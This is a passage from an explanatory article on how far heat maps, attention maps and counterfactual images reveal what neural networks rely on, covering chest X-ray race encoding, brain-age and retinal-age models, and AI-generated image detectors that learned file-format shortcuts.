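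How strongly a network encodes race also depends on how it is trained. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), also from Glocker's group, found larger differences between racial groups in the activations of a chest X-ray foundation model than in those of a classifier trained on one collection. Sutariya and Petersen trained a disease classifier on frontal views only, with one image per patient and random rotations and flips. Their race probe reached only 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in the 2021 preprint. The comparison is not exact, because they included Hispanic patients as a fourth group and balanced the test data by disease.

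They also retrained the classifier on images masked to show only the lungs and a margin around them. On new patients from the same collection, the race probe's score barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.63, as expected if the information is redundant. On X-rays from another hospital, it fell from 0.62 to 0.57, but the AUC for disease also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. Instead of masking, cropping each image to a box around the lungs lowered the probe's score to 0.59 on the outside data and left the AUC for disease almost unchanged. Cropping also narrowed the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups on that data from 0.078 to 0.068. With masking, the gap was 0.079, even though masking removed more of the information about race.

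## Age in brain scans, retinal photographs and faces

A person's true age is usually on record, so it is easy to measure how accurately a network estimates it. Neuroscientists call an estimate made from a brain scan *brain age*. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce (2026), in *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, tested four public models that estimate brain age from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. On scans from studies outside the models' training data, the best two were wrong by an average of 3.7 and 3.9 years. All four models estimated higher brain ages, relative to true age, for patients with Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people. Researchers hope to use the gap between brain age and true age as a marker of disease, so they want to know which parts of a scan produce it.

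Researchers usually look for the answer with heat maps. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies that applied explanation methods to neural networks. They note that most of these methods come from computer vision, and that researchers often choose one without considering its known weaknesses.

### Conflicting maps of the same network

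In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate age and applied it to brain scans of 142 patients with multiple sclerosis. Patients with this disease often have enlarged lateral ventricles, two fluid-filled cavities in the brain that also grow in normal ageing. The researchers compared these patients with healthy people of similar age, sex, education, income and genetic background. They used several methods to make heat maps for all the scans, and tested at each *voxel* (a pixel in three dimensions) whether the heat map values differed between the two groups.

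In maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the ventricles contributed more to the estimated age in patients. That would mean the network treats the effects of the disease as signs of ageing. In maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input × gradient, the ventricles contributed less in patients, as if the network had learned to give less weight to ventricles enlarged by the disease. The researchers retrained the network from a different random start and found the same disagreement between the methods.

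Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two accounts cannot both be true. The methods measure different things, but that is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement. SmoothGrad measures how much the output would respond to a small change, while relevance propagation divides up the output itself. If the network's response to ventricle size levels off, very large ventricles could add many years to the estimate even though a small further change would add nothing. DeepLift should register that kind of contribution because it compares each scan with a reference, but its maps agreed with SmoothGrad's.

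### How the two kinds of map are computed

The simplest heat map is the gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each voxel became slightly brighter. Gradients are noisy, so *SmoothGrad* adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the input several times and averages the results:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

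Siegel and colleagues used 20 noisy copies of each scan.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer before, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the voxels. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of strength $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to that unit. The basic rule hands back relevance in proportion to these contributions:

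$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

This rule gives the same map as *input × gradient*, which multiplies each voxel's value by its gradient. Such maps look noisy on photographs, so researchers developed rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. One rule drops the negative contributions. Another, called α2β1, assigns a total of twice the unit's relevance to the positive contributions and −1 times its relevance to the negative ones.

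For example, suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of +3 and −2. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 3 and −2, the positive-only rule assigns 1 and 0, and α2β1 assigns 2 and −1. Under α2β1, the positive relevance is twice as large as the negative relevance even if the contributions almost cancel.

This could explain the conflict over multiple sclerosis. If the network detects the disease and subtracts a correction for the enlarged ventricles, a rule that drops or shrinks negative contributions will still show the ventricles as adding years. Siegel and colleagues list the loss of negative contributions as one of three plausible causes of LRP's errors, but they have not yet tested the three separately.

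### Targets with a known location

It is hard to check a heat map when nobody knows what the network relies on. Siegel and colleagues dealt with this by controlling what the networks had to predict, without altering the scans. They used about 45,000 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and set four kinds of task:

- Predict a measure of one brain region, such as the volume of the left hippocampus, after a correction that removes the influence of the rest of the brain.
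- Detect an "artificial disease", which the researchers defined by unusual values in two separate regions.
- Predict a person's *lesion load*, the total volume of small bright spots in the brain's white matter. The spots lie in different places in different people.
- Predict the person's age, for which no true location exists.

The correction is necessary because brain measurements tend to vary together. A network could estimate the size of the hippocampus from the ventricles, and a map that highlighted the ventricles would then be right. To prevent this, the researchers collected measurements of other regions, 99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex, and left out any that involved the target region. They reduced these to their main patterns of shared variation, $p_1, \dots, p_m$, and used linear regression to predict the raw measure $v$ from those patterns. The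 corrected target $c$ is the part that the regression could not predict:

$$c = v - \Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \beta_k\, p_k\Big)$$

They chose the number of patterns $m$ by eye, looking for the value at which the correlations between the target and the scans were best confined to the region.

To test the correction, they blanked out the region in every scan and trained new networks. The share of variance the network could explain ($R^2$) fell from 0.74 to 0 for the pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain. It fell to 0.04 or less for nine of the ten measures, and to 0.31 for the tenth, the brain stem. The rest of the scan alone therefore contains almost no information about most of the corrected targets.

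The rest of the scan may still be useful in combination with the region. Suppose the raw size of a region is $h = g + l$, where $g$ follows the size of the whole brain and $l$ is a local deviation unrelated to $g$. The corrected target is $l$. A network given only the rest of the brain can estimate $g$, but $g$ does not predict $l$. If the network is also given the region, it can estimate $h$ and subtract $g$ to get $l$. An accurate network may therefore use the entire brain as context, and a map that shows this would be correct.

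Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They argue that in medicine a map should prioritize regions directly connected to the target. This preference is reasonable, but it means some of the "false" highlights in their tests could reflect real use of context.

### Scores for the three methods

The researchers counted a *hit* if the correct region was among the three highest-scoring regions in a map. They counted *false positives* where a map had strong values more than 2 cm outside the region. Siegel and colleagues report these rates for eight of the measures. The range for LRP covers four sets of rules:

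| Target | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
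| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

Grad-CAM's hit rate ranged from 0 to 0.84. The researchers also tried it on earlier layers, which have finer detail than the last one. Moving one group of layers earlier raised the hit rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65 but lowered the rate for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08, so a user who did not already know the right answer would have no way to choose the layer.

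LRP's errors matter more for diffuse properties. Its maps often showed broad patterns on both sides of the brain, although each of these targets measured one structure on one side. Siegel and colleagues warn that such patterns are easy to mistake for real distributed effects. A researcher who expects the evidence to be spread out would take such a map as confirmation, even if the network relied on a single small region, so a widespread LRP map is weak evidence that a property is diffuse.

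Real use of context could explain some of these patterns, but probably not most. For the same caudate volume network, the false-positive rate was 0.29 with one set of LRP rules and 0.59 with another, which means that much of the pattern depends on the rules. The researchers also found that LRP tends to highlight high-contrast areas, such as the borders between fluid and tissue around the ventricles, whatever the target.

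They trace the problem to the photographs on which specialists tuned these methods. On 7,769 everyday photographs with outlined objects, the ranking reversed, and LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad. Objects in photographs have sharp edges, so rules that favour edges help there. The outlines only approximate what a network uses, because it may also use the background. Input × gradient, which is LRP with its basic rule, did well on the brain scans, so the fault seems to lie in the tuned rules rather than in the idea of passing relevance backwards. A second type of network, DenseNet-121, gave the same overall pattern.

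### Signals in several regions

SmoothGrad also did well when the evidence lay in more than one place. For one artificial disease, the "patients" were people with a large gyrus rectus (a fold at the front of the brain) and a small caudate (a structure deep inside it). A region counted as large if its corrected measure was above the 60th percentile and small if it was at or below the 40th, and the researchers left out everyone with a value in between. This is a joint property, because neither region alone is enough to make someone a patient. The other disease combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The networks detected the two diseases with accuracies of 83% and 80%. Since about three quarters of the people were healthy, labelling everyone healthy would give about 75%, so the networks had learned the rules only in part.

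Lesion load is an additive property, since it is the sum of the volumes of all the spots. The network for this task explained 93% of the variance. The researchers compared each map with an outline of that person's own lesions and measured the fraction of the map that fell inside:

$$\text{relevance mass accuracy} = \frac{\text{sum of map values inside the true region}}{\text{sum of all map values}}$$

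SmoothGrad scored highest of all the methods on lesions, and its average maps for an artificial disease marked both regions. Across the tasks with a known location, it significantly outperformed every version of LRP and Grad-CAM. So a heat map can recover evidence from several places at once, and the failures of the two most popular methods do not mean that all heat-map methods fail.

These tests still favour heat maps in some respects. A lesion or a brain region has a boundary, unlike a texture or a slight change of brightness across the entire brain. Siegel and colleagues also kept only the highest 1% of values in each map, because this gave the best scores in nearly all cases. That step would remove weak evidence spread evenly over the brain. For individual people, the maps of lesions were less sharp than those of simple targets.

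A SmoothGrad map also cannot show how the parts of a property combine. For example, three parts might again each have the value 1, with a little noise added. If the output is their maximum, each part is the largest in a third of the noisy copies, so its average gradient is 1/3. The gradient for each part is also 1/3 if the output is their average, and about 1 if it is their product. The researchers rescale every map before comparing it with others, which makes these three maps identical.

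### Which regions matter for brain age

For age itself, Siegel and colleagues could check only whether the maps were plausible. They took a list of 17 regions that an earlier study of several samples had linked to ageing, ranked the regions in each person's map, and counted how many of the top 17 were on the list. The top regions in SmoothGrad's maps overlapped well with the list.

This kind of check compares the map with the biology of ageing rather than with the network. If the network relied on a scanner artefact, a correct map would fail the check. A wrong map could pass because the list includes the ventricles and the brain stem, which have the strong contrast that LRP tends to highlight whatever the network does.

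The same doubt applies to the interpretation in the 2026 study of four public models. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce applied LRP to the two most accurate models, Pyment and BrainAgeNeXt, using scans of healthy people from four datasets. They averaged the relevance within each brain region and summed the results. The right lateral ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, scored highest for both models. It scored 0.53 for Pyment, ahead of the third ventricle at 0.40, and 1.61 for BrainAgeNeXt, ahead of the left lateral ventricle at 1.18.

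In the set with the oldest people, however, both halves of the cerebellum ranked above every ventricle for BrainAgeNeXt, and the right lateral ventricle was only fifth. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce suggest that the model may have adapted to changes in older brains. The ventricles grow with age, so a network could plausibly use them. But we would also expect the ventricles to get high LRP scores because the method favors contrast, and the ranking does not distinguish between the two explanations.

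The same study also has evidence that does not depend on the maps. The healthy people in the oldest set had smaller ventricles than is normal for their age, and both models underestimated their ages, Pyment by 4.9 years and BrainAgeNeXt by 2.6. This is consistent with the models relying on ventricle size, but also with a common statistical bias in which models of this kind tend to underestimate the ages of old people and overestimate those of young people.

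*Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (Juglan, Ligero and colleagues, 2026) combines input × gradient maps with correlations between the grey-matter volumes of 139 brain regions and both the network's age estimates and people's true ages. The correlations do not depend on any rule for dividing up relevance. But brain regions shrink together as people age, so the estimates will correlate with a region's volume even if the network ignores that region. The correlations show which regions' volumes vary with the estimates, but finding out which regions affect the estimates requires an intervention.

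### Attention maps of the retina

The back of the eye shows age too. In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026) adapted RETFound, a large network for retinal photographs, to estimate age. Its average error was 2.85 years for 71,343 people in UK Biobank and 3.35 years in a separate Dutch study.

RETFound is a *vision transformer*, a network that divides a picture into patches and passes information between them. It computes a weight for every pair of patches, and an *attention map* displays these weights. In earlier networks for retinal age, such maps highlighted the blood vessels, the macula (the area of sharpest vision) and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Trofimova and colleagues take this as a sign that information about age is spread across several parts of the retina.

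Attention maps are only indirect evidence of shared information. A high weight means information flows from one patch to another, but later layers may ignore it. A network can also use one patch while other patches contain the same information. The accuracy of models trained on one sex is more direct evidence. A model trained only on men estimated women's ages with an average error of 3.07 years, compared with 2.92 years for a model trained on women.

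Blood vessels also seem to play a larger part in women, according to both the attention maps and an analysis of genes associated with the gap between estimated and true age. The genetic result makes the finding more credible because it does not depend on attention weights. But the model trained on men was almost as accurate for women, so even if the models rely on different evidence, that does not mean either kind is missing from the images of one sex.

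### Images that show what would have to change

When a map of a face highlights the area around the eyes, the network could be responding to wrinkles, drooping eyelids or glasses, and the map does not show which. A *counterfactual image* shows how the picture would have to change for the network's prediction to be different.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, an early system that makes such images one attribute at a time. It uses a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Its generator, StyleGAN2, builds each picture from a long list of numbers called *style coordinates*, many of which control a single visible feature.

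An ordinary generator has no connection with the classifier that one wants to explain, so it might leave out details that matter to the classifier. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the training of the generator:

1. An encoder $E$ compresses a real image $x$ into a short code.
2. The generator receives the code together with the classifier's output $C(x)$, computes the style coordinates, and produces a copy $x'$.
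3. Training rewards copies that the discriminator takes for real and that resemble the original, both in their pixels and in their codes.
4. Training also penalizes any difference between the classifier's outputs for the copy and for the original, with the term $D_{\text{KL}}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)]$. This is zero if the two outputs are the same.

The next stage is a search for the coordinates that affect the classifier. To find what makes faces look old to it, the program takes images that the classifier calls young. It changes each coordinate $s$ in each direction $d$ and records the change in the classifier's score for class $y$, here "old":

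$$\Delta[x, s, d] = C_y(\tilde{x}) - C_y(x)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image. The program averages these changes over all the images and keeps the coordinate with the largest average. It discards any coordinate that raises the score whether it is increased or decreased, since its effect is inconsistent. It then sets aside the images that the chosen coordinate affected strongly and repeats the search on the rest, so that later coordinates account for faces that earlier ones did not.

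### What the age classifier responded to

The researchers applied StylEx to a classifier that sorted portraits into "perceived young" and "perceived old". They showed people short animations in which one attribute changed and asked them to find the same attribute in another pair of animations. People were right 98.3% of the time, compared with 85% for coordinates from an earlier selection method and 50% expected from guessing. Other participants described each change in one to four words. For the top attribute of the age classifier, all of them used the word "glasses".

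Glasses are a localized but unreliable sign of age, so a classifier that depends on them may misjudge the age of young people who wear them.

Changing up to ten of the top attributes reversed the classifier's decision for 93.9% of 1,000 random portraits, compared with 16.9% for the earlier selection method. Invisible patterns that fool the classifier cannot account for much of this effect on faces. The generator could have learned to add such patterns because it was trained with the classifier, but a generator trained without the classifier still reached 93.0% on the same task. For diabetic macular oedema in retinal photographs, training with the classifier raised the figure from 0% to 100%, because the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes.

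The attributes that mattered most for a particular person sometimes differed from those with the largest average effect. For one portrait, *Explaining in Style* shows five other attributes that each considerably changed the classifier's estimate. For a picture of a diseased leaf, changing any one of three attributes had a small effect, but changing all three reversed the decision.

Such edits can also show how the classifier combines evidence. If any one sign of age were enough, a single edit could turn "young" into "old", but the reverse would require removing every sign. If the classifier required all the signs together, the pattern would be the opposite. Counting the edits needed in each direction would distinguish these cases.

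In *Introducing StylEx*, written for a general audience, Lang and Mosseri (2022) stress that the system explains the classifier and not reality. The attributes it finds may reveal a bias in the training data, which the developers count as one of its uses. Bias in the generator's own training pictures is a harder problem. If older people in those pictures wear glasses more often, the coordinate that adds glasses might also age the skin slightly, and the classifier may be responding to the skin rather than the glasses.

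The human evaluation does not rule this out. Participants who described the changes had to name the most prominent one, so they had no reason to mention a fainter one. Comparing photographs of the same people with and without glasses would test the effect of glasses alone.

### Counterfactual images for a number

An edit meant to change a network's estimate of age in years needs a target age, because the network has no decision boundary to cross, as a classifier does. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, call this target the *reference value* and give the example of asking how a person would look at 20 or at 80.

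They use *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, a clean image $x_0$ is mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$ in proportions that depend on the step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image step by step. It is useful here because adjusting the pixels directly until the network's estimate changes usually produces an *adversarial example*, a picture with faint, meaningless patterns that happen to change the output.

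Ha and Bender developed two ways to avoid this. The first adjusts the pixels and passes each attempt through the diffusion model, which adds some noise and then removes it. This filters out the meaningless patterns and leaves changes that look natural. A final step keeps only the areas that changed most and blends them into the original.

The other method works on a compressed description of the image. An encoder produces a code $z$ for the main content, such as the features of a face, and a separate code for fine random detail. The method changes only the main code, until the estimate of the network $r$ for the new image $\hat{x}'$ is within 0.05 of the reference value $\tilde{y}$ on the network's scale:

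$$\min_{z'} \; \big(r(\hat{x}') - \tilde{y}\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z - z' \rVert_1$$

The second term keeps the new code $z'$ close to the original one.

They tested both methods on portraits of celebrities and on artificial images. The edits exposed shortcuts that the networks had learned. Which features changed also depended on the range of values involved. If this holds for age, the signs that separate 20 from 30 may differ from those that separate 60 from 70, in which case no single list of attributes would cover the full scale.

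Ha and Bender also found that large changes in the estimate required large changes to the picture, so small, selective edits were harder to find than for classifiers. In the pixel method, they had to drop the usual penalty for moving too far from the original because it kept the estimate from changing enough. This would be expected if the evidence is spread over many features. It also shows a problem with preferring the smallest possible edit, as many counterfactual methods do. This preference favours local changes and may hide the network's use of evidence from the entire image. The pixel method's edits were more selective, while those from the compressed code were of higher quality and allowed larger changes. Unlike StylEx, neither method separates the changes into individual attributes, so it remains unclear how much each change contributes.

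In *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to redraw a person's brain scan at a different age. During training, the model changes the scan to the new age and back, and is penalized for any difference from the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. When the model redrew a 79-year-old woman's scan at younger ages, the ventricles were smaller and the cortex looked thicker. When it redrew the scan at age 89, the ventricles were larger and the cortex was thinner.

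A separate network that estimates age was wrong by 7.87 years on average for the redrawn scans, compared with 2.23 years for real ones. Either the edits often miss the intended age, or the network has trouble with artificial scans. The edits show how ageing appears in the training data and do not explain how any particular brain-age network estimates age. The ventricles and the cortex change together, so running such a network on these scans would not show which of the two it uses. To resolve the conflict over multiple sclerosis, researchers would need to alter only the ventricles and compare how much the estimated age changes in patients and in healthy people.

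## Signs that a whole picture was made by AI

Some AI-generated pictures have a flaw in one place, such as a hand with six fingers. Generators also leave faint statistical traces in the texture of the whole image, and a detector can use these even when the picture looks flawless. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for photographs in customer reviews on an online marketplace, described in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. Marketplaces approve refunds based on such photographs, so a customer who is refused one may ask why. The researchers therefore tested whether a heat map could serve as evidence for the detector's classification.

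The researchers collected 169,751 real review photographs and made 16,776 artificial ones with ten generators. They put all pictures of a given product into either the training data or the test data. For the detector, they combined a frozen image network with 44 hand-designed measurements of fine detail and trained only a small classifier on top.

### A detector of file formats

The researchers scored the detector by *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are generated, and recall is the share of generated images that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging an image varies. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.09, the share of generated images in the data.

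The first detector scored 0.9999. However, the hosting service had converted the real photographs to WebP, while the generated images were JPEG files. The two formats leave different compression traces in the pixels. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

The conversion might also have destroyed real traces of generation. To check this, Kuturin and colleagues ran the same test on five public detectors, whose scores moved by at most 0.07. This is weak evidence that the traces survived, because those detectors scored only 0.10 to 0.30 before the conversion and had little room to fall. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tests the same shortcut more cleanly in another collection. Compressing real photographs, which have no traces of generation to destroy, made detectors more likely to classify them correctly as natural. In one collection that *Fusion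 Under Component Failure* (2026) examined, the JPEG header alone separates real from generated images.

A perfectly accurate heat map of the first detector would have shown where the detector found traces of compression. Compression affects the whole frame, as generation does, so the shape of the map would not have revealed the mistake.

### Why converting one class was not enough

The researchers first tried to repair the detector by converting the generated training images to WebP and retraining. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on test images converted the same way. But it caught only 24.7% of generated files in their original format, and its median estimate of the probability that these were fake was 0.0004. The real photographs had gone through the hosting service's converter and the generated images through the researchers' own, and the detector had learned to recognize the researchers'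 converter. In a small manual check, it labelled every file from that converter as fake, including real photographs.

For the second repair, they put both classes through an identical final step, which resized each image and saved it as WebP. They also dropped the 44 measurements of fine detail, which are sensitive to compression. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained all four combinations three times each and tested them on files in their original formats:

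| PR-AUC | Only generated images converted | Both classes converted |
|---|---|---|
| With the 44 measurements | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without them | 0.716 | 0.857 |

On average, converting both classes raised the score by 0.176, and dropping the measurements had no effect. The researchers chose the detector that scored 0.892 for their heat map tests.

Putting every file through the same last step does not erase the effects of earlier processing. In a separate test on converted images, the 44 measurements alone still scored 0.7145, compared with 0.254 for guessing. The researchers also saved the same files in eight different ways. The selected detector's estimate changed by 0.0001 for the median image, but 33% of images crossed the decision threshold in at least one of the eight versions.

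Saving a file differently changes the whole frame at once, which makes it a useful intervention for diffuse evidence. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, turned this into a general test. If $C(x)$ is the detector's estimate that image $x$ is fake and $T$ is a transformation such as compression, the *score shift* is

$$\Delta_T(x) = C(T(x)) - C(x)$$

They average the shift separately over real and generated images. If compression only hides the evidence, the scores of both classes move toward 0.5 from opposite sides, so the two averages roughly cancel. If the detector uses compression as a sign of one class, both averages move in the same direction. A detector they trained on compressed real images and uncompressed generated ones had average shifts of −0.489 for real images and −0.571 for generated ones. When they treated both classes the same way in training, the shifts were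 0.077 and −0.030.

None of the six published detectors tested was free of bias under all the transformations. One became more accurate on one dataset as compression increased, although its scores were moving toward "real" for both real and AI-generated images. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found a similar case in which compression seemed to help, but the trend changed after a correction for file format.

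### A rule for accepting a heat map

Kuturin and colleagues compare each heat map with *detector-blind controls*, which are maps made without using the detector. They accept a heat map only if deleting what it highlights lowers the detector's score more than deleting what a control highlights. Their three controls were random noise, a blob in the centre of the picture, and the picture's edges.

For each map $m$, they run a deletion test that blurs areas instead of blacking them out, and average the fall in the score over its $K$ steps:

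$$A(m,x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s(x) - s(x_{m,k})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score and $x_{m,k}$ is the image after step $k$. The map's *advantage* is $A(m,x) - A(\text{random},x)$, averaged over the images. A map passes if the 95% interval for its advantage lies entirely above zero.

Under this rule, a correct map can fail when the property is diffuse. If the evidence were additive and perfectly even, every order of deletion would lower the score equally, so even a correct map would have an advantage of zero. A map that fails may therefore be wrong, or the evidence may have no order of importance.

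### Edited and fully generated photographs

The researchers applied the rule to 200 photographs with a local edit, such as an inserted object, and to 60 fully generated ones. The first set is meant to represent localized evidence and the second diffuse evidence. They compared the random map with 15 maps from explanation methods and with the centre and edge controls. Twelve of these 17 maps passed on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones.

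The table shows selected results, with an asterisk marking each map that passed. The last column gives each map's overlap with the edited region, measured by *pixel average precision*, which is high when the map ranks pixels inside the region above those outside it.

| Map | Advantage, 200 edited | Advantage, 60 generated | Overlap with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176* | 0.113* | 0.256 |
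| Attention rollout | 0.159* | 0.078* | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155* | 0.059* | 0.466 |
| Object region | 0.135* | 0.037 | 0.424 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045* | 0.052* | 0.138 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 |
| Centre control | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Random control | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

Occlusion, which blurs one patch at a time and records how far the score falls, was among the best methods on both sets. Grad-CAM and its two variants were the only explanation methods that failed on the edited photographs, and they also failed on the generated ones. Grad-CAM itself did worse than the random map on the generated set, with an interval entirely below zero. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, and this detector uses a vision transformer, so the result may not hold for other detectors.

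The drop from twelve maps to eight is weak evidence of a difference between localized and diffuse properties, because the second set is less than a third the size of the first. With 200 generated photographs, the intervals would be narrower by a factor of about $\sqrt{200/60} \approx 1.8$. If the averages stayed the same, three more maps would then pass, including object region and LayerCAM, for a total of eleven.

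The average advantages are more informative because a smaller sample makes them noisier but doesn't systematically lower them. Ten of the twelve maps that passed on the edited photographs had a smaller advantage on the generated ones, as expected if the evidence in generated photographs is spread more evenly. It can't be spread perfectly evenly, since eight maps still beat the random one.

### Overlap with the edit

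High overlap did not predict passing the deletion test. The centre control had almost the highest overlap, because edits tend to be near the middle of the picture, but it failed the test on both sets. Pooling decomposition passed on both, although its overlap was lower than the random map's.

One possible reason is that the detector's evidence lies partly outside the edited region. Kuturin and colleagues compared each edited photograph with its original and found that one of the three editing tools often changed much more than it was asked to. For half of its pictures, at least 34.5% of the changed area was outside the requested region.

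*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) tested this possibility causally on other detectors. To edit even a small region, many editing tools pass the whole picture through an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction slightly alters fine detail everywhere.

The researchers tested the effects of generated content and autoencoder reconstruction separately. One detector classified 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had only been passed through the autoencoder. It classified 89% of edited pictures as fake, and 88% after the researchers put the original content back into the edited region and left the background reconstructed. Its accuracy was 94.9% when given only the background, 94.2% with the full picture, and 74.7% with only the edited region.

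So a local edit can leave evidence throughout a picture. For this detector, a map that highlighted the edited object would score well on overlap even though the detector mostly used other evidence. Kuturin's 200 edited photographs are therefore not a clear example of localized evidence either.

### What fills the deleted region

The results also depend on the detector. Kuturin and colleagues earlier tested maps on the detector from their first repair, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. No map beat the random one on those photographs, probably because the detector hardly responded to the edits. Even the selected detector flagged only 75 of the 200.

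They used the earlier detector to test how the method of filling deleted regions affected the results. When they filled these regions with the average colour instead of blurring them, the advantage changed sign for a family of three methods that work on connected regions. For object region, it went from −0.755 to +2.359. None of these values differed reliably from zero. With the average colour, object region beat the random map on only 53 of 120 images, so a few images must have produced the large positive average.

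The reversal shows that a ranking based on one kind of replacement is unreliable, but not which replacement is right. The researchers did not repeat the check on the selected detector, so all the advantages in the table depend on blurring. This favours occlusion, which also uses blurring to make its map.

No replacement is neutral for a detector of generated images. Blurring removes fine detail that may contain the evidence, a flat colour adds an area without texture, and filling the gap with a generative model would add the traces that the detector looks for. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that common replacements may not remove a feature completely without affecting others. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, adds that the size of the deleted pieces and the choice between measuring confidence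 in the predicted class and in the true one also matter. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) proposes replacements taken from images altered to mislead the detector, but these may change the output for reasons unrelated to the deleted content.

Another approach is to find which level of detail contains the evidence, rather than which part of the picture. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) paired real photographs with regenerated versions and swapped the coarse and fine patterns between them. The detectors, built on large pretrained image networks, relied mostly on the coarse patterns. This test leaves no hole in the picture, and it can find evidence that is spread evenly over the frame.

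### Comparisons with human judgement

Other studies compare heat maps with what people notice. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to outline visible flaws in about 3,000 generated images. The maps of seven existing detectors barely overlapped with these outlines, with IoUs of 0.4% to 9.0%. Four of the detectors were close to chance on these images, so their maps are little evidence of how successful detection works. But even the most accurate detector, at 82.5%, had an IoU of only 9.0%. Some of the maps came from Grad-CAM, which may be partly responsible for the low overlap. The researchers also found, without relying on the maps, that the detectors were not consistently better on images with visible flaws than on those without.

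*AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 heat-map methods with the places that 100 people marked as suspicious, to measure how well the maps matched human expectations. It assumed, based on earlier publications, that the methods reflect what a detector uses. Half of the methods belong to the same family as Grad-CAM, so Kuturin's results make that assumption doubtful.

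Even models that make equally good predictions can have different maps. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several networks to predict how authentic an image seems to people, which is a different task from detecting generated images. Networks of the same type usually produced similar maps each time they were trained, but maps from different types generally agreed only weakly.

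### Building the map into the detector

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the map part of the detector in *EviDet*. Their network gives each of 1,024 patches an evidence score $e_i$ between 0 and 1 and weights the patch's features by $1 + e_i$ before it classifies the image. During training, they test the map on fake images. The detector must still classify an image as fake when mainly the features of high-scoring patches are kept, and must become less confident when those features are suppressed. They change features instead of pixels, so they don't have to fill a hole in the picture.

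This links the map to the decision more closely than a map added afterwards, but patches that aren't highlighted can still affect the decision. A patch with a score of 0 has half the weight of a patch with a score of 1. In a vision transformer, the features of one patch can also contain information from the rest of the picture, so the evidence in a highlighted patch may come from elsewhere. The training also changes what the detector relies on. If the evidence was originally redundant, suppressing a few patches would not have weakened the verdict, so the network has to learn to concentrate its evidence to pass the test.

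## Sentiment in text

In a language model, as in a vision transformer, the activation at one position can contain information from other positions. This matters for sentiment because a word such as "not" or "but" can reverse the effect of words several places away. To classify a film review, a model has to combine evidence from many tokens and store the result. Two early studies, from 2017 and 2023, looked for where it is stored. The networks they examined are tiny by present standards, but researchers have since made similar observations in much larger models.

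### The sentiment neuron

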